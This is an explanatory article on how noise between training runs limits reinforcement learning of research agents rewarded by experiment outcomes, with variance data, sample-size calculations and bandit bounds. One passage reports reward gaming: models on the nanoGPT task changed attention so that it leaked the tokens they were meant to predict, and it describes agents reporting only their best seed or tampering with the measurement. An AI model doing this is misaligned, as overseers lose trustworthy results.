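# Signal-to-noise limits on reinforcement learning from noisy research-outcome rewards

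## Rewarding a policy with the result of an experiment

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Developers of language models use it mostly on tasks that a program can grade, such as math problems with known answers. Machine-learning research can also supply a reward. A language model proposes a change to how a smaller model is trained, a computer runs the training, and the smaller model's accuracy becomes the reward.

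Running the same experiment twice gives two different results. If repeat runs differ by more than a good idea differs from a mediocre one, the reward is mostly luck, and a single result doesn't show how much of it came from the idea. How fast a model can learn research from these rewards, and whether it learns to prefer better ideas at all, depends on how large the difference between ideas is relative to the difference between repeat runs.

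The model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible actions. An action here is a research choice, or idea for short, such as a new learning-rate schedule or a different normalisation layer.

### The nanoGPT task

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of this loop in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, using nanoGPT, a small public codebase for training language models. The task is to improve a program that trains a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The policy reads the existing code and writes an idea in plain English. Another language model turns the idea into code changes, and eight GPUs train the small model for 25 minutes. The program then measures the validation loss, which is lower when the trained model predicts unseen text better.

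The reward is one divided by that loss, or zero if the run fails. The unmodified code reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of about 0.307. Lowering the loss by 0.01 adds only roughly 0.001, so good and indifferent ideas receive nearly the same reward. The task is based on a public contest to reach a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. Si and colleagues instead fixed the time and rewarded the loss, so that experiments would not differ vastly in length.

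### Quality plus luck

Imagine running one idea, a, thousands of times with nothing altered but the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. The results would scatter around an average. Write μ(a) for that average and ε for the distance of a single run from it. The reward is then

r = μ(a) + ε,

where ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The policy receives only the sum. For simplicity let σ be the same for every idea, and let ε follow the normal bell curve wherever a calculation needs a shape. Failed runs do not fit this picture, since a reward of 0 beside a usual 0.307 lies far outside any plausible bell curve. The equation describes runs that finish.

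The noise averages to zero only if the agent runs the experiment as instructed and reports every result. An agent that ran five seeds and reported only the best would receive more than μ(a) on average, and one that tampered with the measurement could receive almost any reward. During early work on the nanoGPT task, models several times changed the attention mechanism in a way that leaked the tokens they were supposed to predict. Si and colleagues responded by freezing the evaluation settings and making the final test predict one token at a time. The analysis here assumes an honest agent, which leaves noise as the only problem.

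Because the noise has mean zero, the better idea keeps the higher average reward however large σ is. This makes the problem milder in one respect than the one *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed, in which a checker marks some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. If the checker errs badly enough, wrong answers get a higher average reward than right ones, and training pushes the policy towards wrong answers.

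### Where the luck comes from

A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on data in a random order. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times varying only the initial weights, another 100 times varying only the data order, and so on through the other sources of randomness. Each source alone produced about as much spread in accuracy as all of them together, so fixing just one would remove little of ε.

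The reason is that training is unstable. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network had 41% accuracy and the original had 31%. The two finished training within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, but over many such runs the one-bit change produced roughly the same spread in results as a new seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 300-million-parameter language model, where varying only the weights or only the data order produced about nine tenths of the spread from varying both. That study used five runs per setting, which would be weak evidence alone, but its result agrees with Summers and Dinneen's larger experiment.

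A lucky seed's advantage seems to come from the combination of its initial weights and data order, so reusing the weights alone probably would not preserve it. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment that paired the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from every other seed. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other weights. Each pairing was run only once, so these results are not conclusive.

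Training runs can differ because of the hardware even when every seed is fixed. A GPU adds up many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and because of rounding the total depends on the order. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry speed test, lists this among the causes of variation, and one of its tasks varied considerably between runs even with the seed fixed. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the weights of otherwise identical GPU runs had drifted apart within 100 training steps. Such differences are enough to change a run's result, since even a single-bit change can do so. Running two ideas on the same seed therefore doesn't guarantee them equal luck, because a change of recipe disturbs training far more than one bit does.

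The finite test set also adds noise to the reward, because two networks of the same real quality will miss different questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so those networks were hardly better than the rest and had mostly been lucky with the first 5,000 pictures. With shorter training, some runs really were better than others on new pictures, and this may well be the case in an experiment that stops after 25 minutes. Either way, the difference is noise in the reward, because it comes from the seed rather than the idea being tested.

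A finite test set also introduces noise that rerunning the experiment on the same questions cannot reveal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers to given questions from the noise due to which questions were drawn. If the questions happen to suit idea a, every run of a benefits, and the benefit becomes part of μ(a) rather than ε. So μ(a) is the average result on the test set in use, which may differ from what the idea is worth elsewhere.

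### Signal, noise and a standing example

For two ideas A and B, the true effect is the difference between their averages, Δ = μ(A) − μ(B). Estimating the seed spread, σ, takes repeated training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trains one configuration with several seeds, averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints, and takes the standard deviation across runs. The error bar that usually accompanies a benchmark score reflects only the number of questions, not the seed spread. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as that error bar.

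The idea spread, τ, is the standard deviation of the true average μ(a) over the ideas that the policy currently proposes. The signal-to-noise ratio is Δ/σ for a comparison of two ideas and τ/σ for a whole set. The idea spread depends on both the policy and the research problem. A policy that proposes nearly the same idea every time has a τ close to zero, even if better ideas exist.

The running example uses round numbers: the noise in a reward has standard deviation σ = 1 accuracy point, the true quality of ideas has standard deviation τ = 0.3 points, and idea A is truly 0.3 points better than idea B. Real values of σ vary widely between tasks. In this example, the ratio of the gap between A and B to σ and the ratio of τ to σ are both 0.3. Over a large batch of ideas, the variance of the rewards is τ² + σ² = 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so true quality accounts for about 8% of the variance and noise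 for the rest.

Now run A once and B once. The difference between the two results has mean 0.3 and standard deviation √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41, because each run brings its own luck. The chance that B comes out ahead is

Φ(−0.3/√2) ≈ 0.416,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The worse idea wins about 42% of the time, and tossing a coin would do only slightly worse. The size of the observed gap is no help either. The two results lie about 1.15 points apart on average, nearly four times the true effect. If A were a full point better, B would still win 24% of the time, and only at a true effect of three points does the figure fall to about 2%.

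### How the reward changes the policy

The simplest setting for studying learning from such rewards is the bandit. A learner picks repeatedly from a fixed set of options, and each option gives a random reward whose average the learner does not know. Here the options are ideas, and the average reward for idea a is μ(a). Rad and colleagues use the same simplification for language models in general, grouping whole written answers into options. The simplification ignores that, in a real network, making one idea more likely also changes the probability of ideas with similar wording.

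A softmax policy keeps a score θ(a) for each idea and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(a′)), with the sum running over all ideas a′.

A higher score means a more frequent choice, and no idea's probability ever reaches exactly zero.

Training should raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) μ(a). The policy gradient is the direction in which the scores must move for J to rise fastest:

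∇J = E[r · ∇ log π(a)],

where E stands for the average over the ideas that the policy draws and the luck of their runs. The intuition is to make whatever the policy just tried more likely, in proportion to the reward that came back. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, write out the resulting update for a softmax policy. After a trial of idea a with reward r, the score θ(a) rises by η(1 − π(a))r, and the score of every other idea a′ falls by ηπ(a′)r. The learning rate η sets how far one update moves the policy. Their paper also includes the short proof that this update is unbiased, meaning that over all possible draws it averages to the true gradient. The noise ε has mean zero and drops out of that average. It does not drop out of any single update.

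As it stands the rule is clumsy. If accuracies lie near 70, every idea the policy tries earns a reward near 70 and gets a large push upwards, good or bad. The remedy is to subtract a reference value b, the baseline:

∇J = E[(r − b) · ∇ log π(a)].

The difference r − b is the advantage, and an idea now gains probability only if its reward exceeds the baseline b. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all ideas sum to one whatever the scores are, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and b only multiplies this zero. A sensible baseline does make the individual updates vary less. The baseline is usually the policy's average reward.

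Some methods train a second network to predict that average. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, avoids the extra network. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

An idea becomes more likely if it beat the others in its group. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and keeps only the reward r minus the group mean. They objected that dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly vary. The nanoGPT task has a single prompt, so there are no questions to weigh against each other, but the division still matters because it erases the size of the differences between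 rewards.

Suppose a group has two runs, A scoring 69.6 and B scoring 70.9. The mean is 70.25 and the standard deviation 0.65, so the advantages are −1 for A and +1 for B. They would be the same if the scores were 70.0 and 70.1, or 60 and 80. So in the standing example, when a group has one run of each idea, the worse idea gets the +1 42% of the time and the better idea gets it 58% of the time. These opposing updates mostly cancel, leaving the policy a net 17 in every hundred that favour the better idea.

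## How large seed-to-seed spread is beside real effects

The running example assumes a true effect of 0.3 points and a seed spread of 1 point. Real experiments may be more or less noisy, and comparing the seed spread measured on a task with the improvements people claim there shows which. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) studied the problem for an earlier generation of models. Most of the measurements below date from 2026 and concern language models.

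### Pre-training small language models

The speed contest behind the nanoGPT task has good data because entrants must repeat their runs. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, require enough runs for each record to show, at p < 0.01, that the recipe's mean loss is 3.28 or lower. Another track fixes everything except the optimizer and its settings. It also has a noise threshold, which Prime Intellect, a company that runs automated attempts at the track, describes as a guard against "seed hacking".

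The blog post *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a submission that added a small learned correction to the attention layers and cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410, saving about half a second. Over ten runs each, the existing code had a mean loss of 3.27941, with a standard deviation of 0.00145, and the new code had a mean loss of 3.27865.

The size of this effect depends on what one holds fixed. The loss fell by 0.00076, about 0.6 of a seed spread, but the new recipe also trained for fewer steps. The old code averages 3.28316 at 1,410 steps, so at equal steps the correction lowers the loss by 0.0045, or about 4.5 seed spreads. However, an agent on the nanoGPT task is rewarded for the loss after a fixed time, and the correction makes each step slower. Interpolating between the old code's two results puts the gain at equal time near 0.002, or 1.6 seed spreads. The post quotes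 p ≈ 0.0014 next to the 0.00076 difference, but that figure matches a test of the new mean against the 3.28 bar, which is the test the rules require. Testing the two losses against each other gives a p-value of about 0.2.

Other small models have seed spreads of the same order. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter model from five sets of initial weights and found a standard deviation of 0.0033 in the loss. The run earlier presented as the winner was the worst of the five. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on three seeds with each of four optimizers. The standard deviations ran from 0.002 to 0.006, while the two gaps the paper highlights were 0.018 and 0.032. The optimizers finished in the same order on every seed, so one run of each would have been enough to rank them.

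Training at larger scale does not obviously remove the spread. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), three repeats of one recipe on a trillion tokens ended with validation losses at most 0.04% apart for one model and 0.064% apart for another. The gap between the highest and lowest of three runs is on average 1.7 standard deviations, so these figures suggest standard deviations of very roughly 0.02% and 0.04%. The speedrun's standard deviation is also about 0.04% of its loss.

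### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Benchmark scores vary much more between seeds than losses do. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared training data and recipes. It then retrained one configuration on three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was wider than every effect the paper had measured, and it withdrew five conclusions. Picking the best-structured training examples, for instance, had beaten a random pick by 0.5 points, about a tenth of that standard deviation. A 6.9-point recipe effect survived because it was estimated over 15 separately trained models.

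A research agent's experiment may itself be a reinforcement learning run. For such runs, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a seed standard deviation of about 0.05, or five percentage points. Verma notes that many published gains are about two points, or 0.4 standard deviations. The chapter does not give the number of runs behind the 0.05, so it is best read as one practitioner's working figure.

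*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reports a far larger spread. Sahu and Pandey trained a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. One of its faults was ignoring the "Remote" filter on a job site, which it clicked in only 5% of the test situations that called for it. Five separate runs of the same corrective update produced models that clicked the filter in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of those situations, a standard deviation of 35 points. An earlier draft of the paper had reported 0 correct clicks out of 14 and concluded that no weight update could teach this skill.

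Their update combines a reward-based term with imitation of a stronger model's corrections. On another fault, failing to stop when the task was done, the reward term alone produced no improvement, and all the learning came from imitation. The result is therefore better evidence about training agents in general than about reinforcement learning specifically.

Most of the spread comes from sources other than the seed. Sahu and Pandey crossed three independently collected batches of training data with eight seeds. On the filter task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Most of the remainder was unexplained differences between nominally identical runs. When they instead drew the batches from a single collection, the standard deviation halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, and the complete failures disappeared from the sample. For a research agent's reward, σ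 therefore has to include everything that changes when the whole experiment is repeated.

The results of the ten runs on this task also fell into two clusters, one near 9% and the other near 80%, rather than a bell curve. Ten runs are too few to be sure of this pattern, but if it holds, almost no run scores near the average of about 50%.

Sahu and Pandey then considered how such noise would affect published results. Papers on similar agents claim gains of a few points to about 20 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a single-run comparison would get the sign of a 7.7-point gain wrong 33–44% of the time, and that of a 20-point gain wrong 25–34% of the time. This assumes that the other agents are as unstable as theirs, which nobody has checked.

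### Training-run variance and evaluation noise

Part of the spread between runs may come from the test rather than the training. If a model samples its answers at random, the same weights score differently each time. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two types of small agent on 30 seeds each in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of grid-world games. Agents with a memory succeeded on 84.0% of test maps (standard deviation across seeds 8.7 points), and agents without one succeeded on 58.9% (8.2 points). To measure how much of the spread came from the test, Reveron-Fonseca replayed each of the 60 trained agents three more times with its weights unchanged.

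Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the agent with memory and 37% for the other. Eliminating it would lower the two standard deviations only to about 8.0 and 6.5 points, because most of the difference between runs came from some seeds producing better agents. By contrast, a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task was 76% evaluation noise, and replaying changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. The noise in a reward therefore depends partly on how one scores the run.

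Both agents trained on the same 30 seeds, but this did essentially nothing to reduce the noise in the comparison between them. The confidence interval for the 25-point gap implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 12 points across seeds, the same as two unrelated sets of runs would give.

For language models, the sampling of test questions also adds noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found an error bar of ±3.4 points from this source, about half the size of the training variation. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as such figures usually are, the standard deviation is 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 for training. Test-set noise matters even less in pre-training. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss across seeds, and still 0.00267 after subtracting the error due to a finite validation set.

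On a small test, sampling error can exceed the seed-to-seed spread. By Verma's figures, a 36-question test has a standard error of about 8 points when the model gets half the questions right, compared with a seed spread of 5 points. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to just over 2 points. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a 500-question test.

### Where effects exceed the noise

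Some effects are so large that seed-to-seed spread can't hide them. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) used autoresearch, a public program in which an AI agent edits the training script of a small language model and trains it for five minutes at a time. On a Mac mini, repeated runs of a recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, a unit of loss. Changing the network's depth lowered the loss by 0.353 bits per byte, about nine times that standard deviation.

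The table orders effects by the signal-to-noise ratio. Where a source repeated both sides of a comparison, σ combines the two standard deviations.

| Source | Change | Runs of each configuration | Δ | σ | Δ/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| djdumpling | Halving the width of a layer (harmful) | 10 of the baseline | 0.04 loss | 0.0014 | about 28 |
| Sahu and Pandey | Training an agent to stop when done | 5 | 97 points | 6 | 16 |
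| *Who Moved the Frontier?* | Network depth | 26 of the baseline | 0.353 bits per byte | 0.038 | 9 |
| djdumpling | Attention correction, equal steps | 10 | 0.0045 loss | 0.0010 | 4.5 |
| *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* | Optimizer | 3 | 0.018 to 0.032 loss | at most 0.006 | 3 or more |
| *Who Moved the Frontier?* | Batch size | 26 of the baseline | 0.121 bits per byte | 0.038 | 3 |
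| Reveron-Fonseca | Adding a memory | 30 | 25.1 points | 8.5 | 3 |
| djdumpling | Attention correction, equal time | 10 | 0.002 loss | 0.0013 | 1.6 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Fine-tuning recipe | 15 models in all (σ from 3 repeats of one configuration) | 6.9 points | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Sahu and Pandey | Training an agent to click a filter | 5 | 48 points | 35 | 1.4 |
| Verma | A typical published gain | not given | 2 points | 5 | 0.4 |
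| Sahu and Pandey | A 7.7-point published gain | 10 | 7.7 points | 30 | 0.3 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Selecting training examples | 1 (σ from 3 repeats of one configuration) | 0.5 points | 4.4 | 0.1 |

The running example's ratio of 0.3 is near the low end, like those for small gains in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is too low for most of the pre-training changes listed here, but these are mostly changes that somebody thought worth reporting.

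A single run can reveal a broken recipe. In djdumpling's project, the team dropped about a third of its ideas after one run. One idea made training diverge from every starting value the team tried, and another ran faster but missed the loss target by 0.04. On the nanoGPT task, a failed run gets zero reward, so an agent can learn what not to do from single runs.

Large gains are just as visible when the starting point leaves room for improvement. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had a language model tune the training of a spacecraft controller. Their system first measures the seed spread of the default settings, then reruns the best candidate on fresh seeds and counts a gain only if it exceeds two seed spreads. For a rendezvous manoeuvre, the gain was about 15 seed spreads.

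Refining a strong baseline is different because the easy improvements have already been made, while the noise remains. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team of AI agents improved a small language model through five-minute runs on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Starting from the original code, the agents lowered the loss by about 0.020 bits per byte in 34 experiments. Starting from an already improved version, they lowered it by 0.0047 in another 93 experiments, about a twelfth of the earlier rate per experiment. The system accepted seven changes in this second stage, worth about 0.0007 each on average, and one of them only corrected the starting score for noise.

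*Record* (2026), an entry in a contest for small models trained in ten minutes, reports a standard deviation of 0.0007 bits per byte over five seeds. The setting is comparable to that of Gao and colleagues, and if their runs were about that noisy, their typical late improvement was the size of one standard deviation across seeds. A single run is a poor test of a change that small. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times on a benchmark modelled on the speedrun and estimated that a one-seed check would count about one in seven useless changes as an improvement.

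### Measuring σ for each task

σ has to be measured on the task at hand, because it can differ widely even between similar tasks. The Mac mini runs were more than fifty times as noisy as the contest entry, although both trained small language models for a few minutes and scored them in the same unit. A threshold set as a fixed percentage of the score can also be far off. When the system of Jain and Linares has no measured σ, it uses 5% of the best score so far. For a speedrun loss of 3.28, that would be 0.16, over a hundred times the real seed spread, and the system would classify every recent record as noise.

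The spread can also change with the recipe, which contradicts the simplifying assumption that σ is the same for every idea. Verma found it about three times smaller when training with weights compressed to 4 bits than with the usual 16-bit format. In djdumpling's project, lengthening the training text in stages seemed to raise it from 0.0014 to 0.0023. With eight runs of each, the usual number in that project, chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in ten.

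Repeating an expensive run is often infeasible. *Signal and Noise* proposes instead measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Verma warns against using that number to plan how many seeds to run, because it measures variation within one run, not between runs. A run that has settled into a bad outcome, like the one that never clicked the filter, can have very steady scores across its last checkpoints.

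The usual compromise is three seeds, and three seeds say little about σ. If results follow a bell curve and s is the standard deviation of n runs, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, the chi-square with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives 95% intervals for the true σ:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.3 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.9 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.8 s |
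| 30 | 0.80 s | 1.3 s |

For the Greek fine-tuning runs, s = 4.4 points, so σ could be anything from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the recipe effect's ratio of 1.6 could be as low as 0.25 or as high as 3. Underestimates are more common than overestimates. With three runs, s falls below σ 63% of the time and below half of σ 22% of the time. In the latter case, every effect would look more than twice as large relative to σ as it is.

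Pooling runs helps when several recipes have about the same spread. Three runs of each of ten recipes give as much information about a shared σ as 21 runs of one recipe, and narrow the interval to between 0.77 and 1.44 times the estimate.

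## How many experiments are needed to tell a better choice from a luckier one

Repeating an experiment averages out luck, but slowly. If A and B each get n runs, the difference between their average results has mean Δ and standard deviation σ√(2/n), so quadrupling the runs only halves the noise.

Statisticians choose n by fixing two error rates in advance. When the ideas are equally good, the test should report a difference at most 5% of the time. When they differ by Δ, it should detect this at least 80% of the time, a figure statisticians call the power of the test. Keeping false alarms to 5% puts the threshold for reporting a difference at z_α = 1.96 standard deviations. Reaching 80% power requires the true effect to lie another z_β = 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold. Setting Δ = (z_α + z_β)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

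n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/Δ²

runs of each idea. In the running example, with Δ = 0.3 and σ = 1, this comes to about 175 runs of A and 175 of B. At 25 minutes a run, as on the nanoGPT task, one such comparison would occupy eight GPUs for six days. Halving Δ quadruples n, so a true effect of 0.15 points takes about 700 runs of each idea.

| Δ/σ | Runs of each idea | An effect of about this size |
|---|---|---|
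| 0.1 | 1,570 | Selecting training examples in the Greek fine-tuning study |
| 0.3 | 175 | The running example |
| 0.4 | 99 | Verma's typical published gain |
| 1.6 | 7 | The speedrun's attention correction at equal time |
| 3 | 2 | Adding a memory to a grid-world agent |

These figures assume a known σ. If σ has to be estimated from the same few runs, the small numbers at the bottom go up by one or two.

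A developer who has to pick one of the two ideas can skip the test and take the one with the higher average. The chance of picking the worse idea falls from 42% with one run of each to 25% with ten and 5% with 61. That is far fewer runs than the 175 the test needs, but the number required for a given error rate still grows as σ²/Δ².

### Evidence from a single run

The factor 1/Δ² is not a weakness of averaging that a better algorithm could remove. Suppose an idea's true average is either m or m + Δ, and a run comes back with result r. One can compute how much more probable r is under one hypothesis than under the other, and the logarithm of that ratio measures the evidence in the run. Its average value, when one of the hypotheses is true, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For two bell curves with the same σ it equals

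Δ²/2σ²,

which is 0.045 in the running example. The evidence in a single run varies around this average with a standard deviation of Δ/σ = 0.3. A typical run therefore shifts the odds by about a quarter in one direction or the other, while the average drift towards the truth is less than 5%.

The divergence grows with the square of Δ because it is zero at Δ = 0 and never negative, so near zero it curves upward like a parabola. Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* shows that this holds for most smooth families of distributions, not only the bell curve. Not knowing σ also makes little difference when the effect is small. By the book's formulas, an agent that doesn't know σ gets ½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ²) from each run, or 0.043 instead of 0.045.

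For any algorithm, the total evidence that distinguishes one possible world from another is the sum, over all ideas, of the expected number of runs of each idea times the evidence per run. The algorithm's decision rule cancels out of the calculation because, given the same results so far, it would make the same next choice in either world. Its choices therefore add no evidence beyond the results. An algorithm can choose which ideas to run, but the noise limits how much evidence each run provides.

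Being right with probability 1 − δ in both worlds requires roughly ln(1/δ) of evidence. For δ = 5%, the exact figure is 2.65. In the easiest version of the problem, the agent knows the two true averages and only has to find out which idea has which. It then needs about 2.65/0.045 ≈ 59 runs in total if it uses Abraham Wald's 1945 test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) compares Wald's test with one whose size is fixed in advance. When the averages are known and δ is very small, stopping early takes only a quarter as many runs. The paper proves that this saving disappears when the averages are unknown, as they are in research. Both approaches then need about 8σ²/Δ² · ln(1/δ) runs in total, because the agent must also rule out the possibility that the two averages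 lie close to their midpoint, in the opposite order. Each average has to shift by only about Δ/2 for that to be true, so each run provides a quarter as much evidence as when the averages are known, about 0.011.

At δ = 5%, that means at least 236 runs on average in the running example. The earlier total of 122 (61 of each) is lower because it relies on knowing beforehand that the gap is 0.3. If the gap were smaller, a procedure that always stopped at 122 runs would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

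Unequal noise changes these figures only a little. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the best plan gives each idea runs in proportion to its standard deviation, and that an equal split needs at most twice as many runs as that plan. For the two speedrun recipes, whose standard deviations seemed to be 0.0014 and 0.0023, an equal split would need about 6% more runs.

### Naming the best of many ideas

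With k ideas, the same reasoning applies to each of them. Say idea 1 is the best and idea a is worse by Δ_a. Now imagine a second world, identical except that idea a is slightly better than idea 1. A reliable algorithm must answer "1" in the first world and "a" in the second. Only runs of idea a can distinguish the two worlds, and each carries evidence Δ_a²/2σ². The algorithm must therefore run idea a at least (2σ²/Δ_a²) ln(1/2.4δ) times on average, where ln(1/2.4δ) is a convenient lower estimate of the evidence required. Idea 1 needs its own runs, to exclude the world in which it is worse than the runner-up. Adding these up, Kaufmann and colleagues get

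total runs ≥ Σ (2σ²/Δ_a²) ln(1/2.4δ),

where the sum runs over all k ideas and idea 1 takes the runner-up's gap.

This treats the alternative worlds one at a time. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) combines them into a bound that an algorithm can reach as δ goes to zero. For Gaussian noise, the bound is between one and two times Σ 2σ²/Δ_a², multiplied by the required evidence. If one idea out of ten is 0.3 points better than the other nine, the bound is 942 runs for 95% reliability. The best plan gives a quarter of those runs to the leading idea and a twelfth to each of the others. If one idea out of a hundred is better by the same margin, the minimum is about 7,060 runs.

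Accepting any idea within ε of the best avoids wasting runs on near-ties, but the number of runs needed still grows with the number of ideas. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that every algorithm needs on the order of (k/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials in the worst case, a bound that an earlier algorithm matches. The proof treats ideas as coins. In the base case, coin 0 lands heads slightly more than half the time and the others are fair. Each alternative case makes one other coin better than coin 0. An algorithm that tosses that coin too rarely gets much the same results in both cases, so it will choose coin 0 too often in the case where that is wrong. Even an agent that knows the full list of true qualities, but not which idea has which quality, needs on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² trials.

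All these bounds apply to algorithms that must be reliable whatever the truth is. They don't cover an agent that always names idea 1, which needs no experiments and is right whenever idea 1 is the best. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about which training methods tend to work, so they start with evidence from other people's experiments and may need fewer of their own. The bounds limit what a model can add to that knowledge from the rewards.

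### Losing little while learning

An agent that never has to identify the best idea can instead aim to keep its average result high throughout. Its regret is the total reward it loses, over all n runs, by not always choosing the best idea. Running a worse idea once adds only Δ_a to the regret, so confusing two similar ideas loses little reward.

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved the classic lower bound on regret. It covers algorithms that do reasonably well on every problem, in the sense that their regret grows more slowly than any power of n. Such an algorithm has to keep checking that an apparently worse idea isn't better after all, and the evidence it needs grows like ln n. It therefore runs idea a at least about (2σ²/Δ_a²) ln n times, and multiplying by the cost of each run gives

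regret ≥ Σ (2σ²/Δ_a) ln n,

summed over the worse ideas. The cost in regret grows as 1/Δ, although the cost in runs grows as 1/Δ². In the running example, over 10,000 runs, this means about 205 runs of B and a total loss of 61 points, or 0.006 points per run.

The formula holds only in the limit of very many runs. At 200 runs it gives a regret of 35 points, but an agent that tossed a coin every time would lose only 30. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, worked out what happens before the limit. At first the algorithm can't tell the ideas apart, so it tries them about equally often and loses a constant amount per run. Then differences become visible, and after this transition regret grows logarithmically. They warn that applications with many choices may never reach this last phase. A research agent with a few thousand experiments and hundreds of ideas could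 easily use all its experiments in the first phase.

Mei and colleagues proved that policy gradient's regret also eventually grows logarithmically. But in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) found bandit problems with many choices where the regret stays far above the Lai–Robbins bound.

The worst-case bound is more useful for limited budgets because it holds at every n that is at least k − 1. For any algorithm, there is some set of k ideas on which the regret is at least of order σ√(kn). The proof in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook starts with a set in which one idea is better than the rest by a small gap Δ. Some other idea must get at most n/(k − 1) runs on average. A second set raises that idea's value by 2Δ, which makes it the best, and leaves the others unchanged. If Δ is about half of σ√(k/n), the algorithm collects too little evidence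 to tell the two sets apart, so its regret is large on at least one of them.

For 100 ideas and 10,000 runs, σ√(kn) is 1,000 points, or 0.1 points per run. The proven lower bound includes a factor of 1/27, so it guarantees a loss of at least 37 points, but known algorithms match σ√(kn) up to a constant. The difficult gap here is about 0.05 points. The agent detects much larger gaps early and loses little if it never detects much smaller ones.

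Keeping regret low makes it harder to identify the best idea reliably at the end. An algorithm with low regret runs inferior ideas as rarely as it can, about 205 times in 10,000 in the example above, so it collects little evidence about them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a proof that algorithms designed for low regret do poorly at recommending a single idea at the end. When the training experiments serve only to teach the policy, the goal should be to improve the ideas that the trained policy proposes rather than to minimize regret during training.

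### Bits per experiment

Information theory gives another measure of how little one noisy result reveals. Take a new idea whose true quality varies with standard deviation τ, and run it once. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, the result carries at most

½ log₂(1 + τ²/σ²)

bits about the idea's quality, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. In the running example this is ½ log₂(1.09) ≈ 0.06 bits, so it takes about sixteen experiments to learn as much as one such answer. By comparison, a correct grade on a math problem that the policy solves half the time carries a full bit. With τ equal to σ, an experiment would carry half a bit.

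Training can discard some of this already limited information. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better idea and differ by 0.3 points. Running each once gives about 0.032 bits of information about which is better. GRPO with a group of two keeps only which one scored higher, leaving about 0.020 bits.

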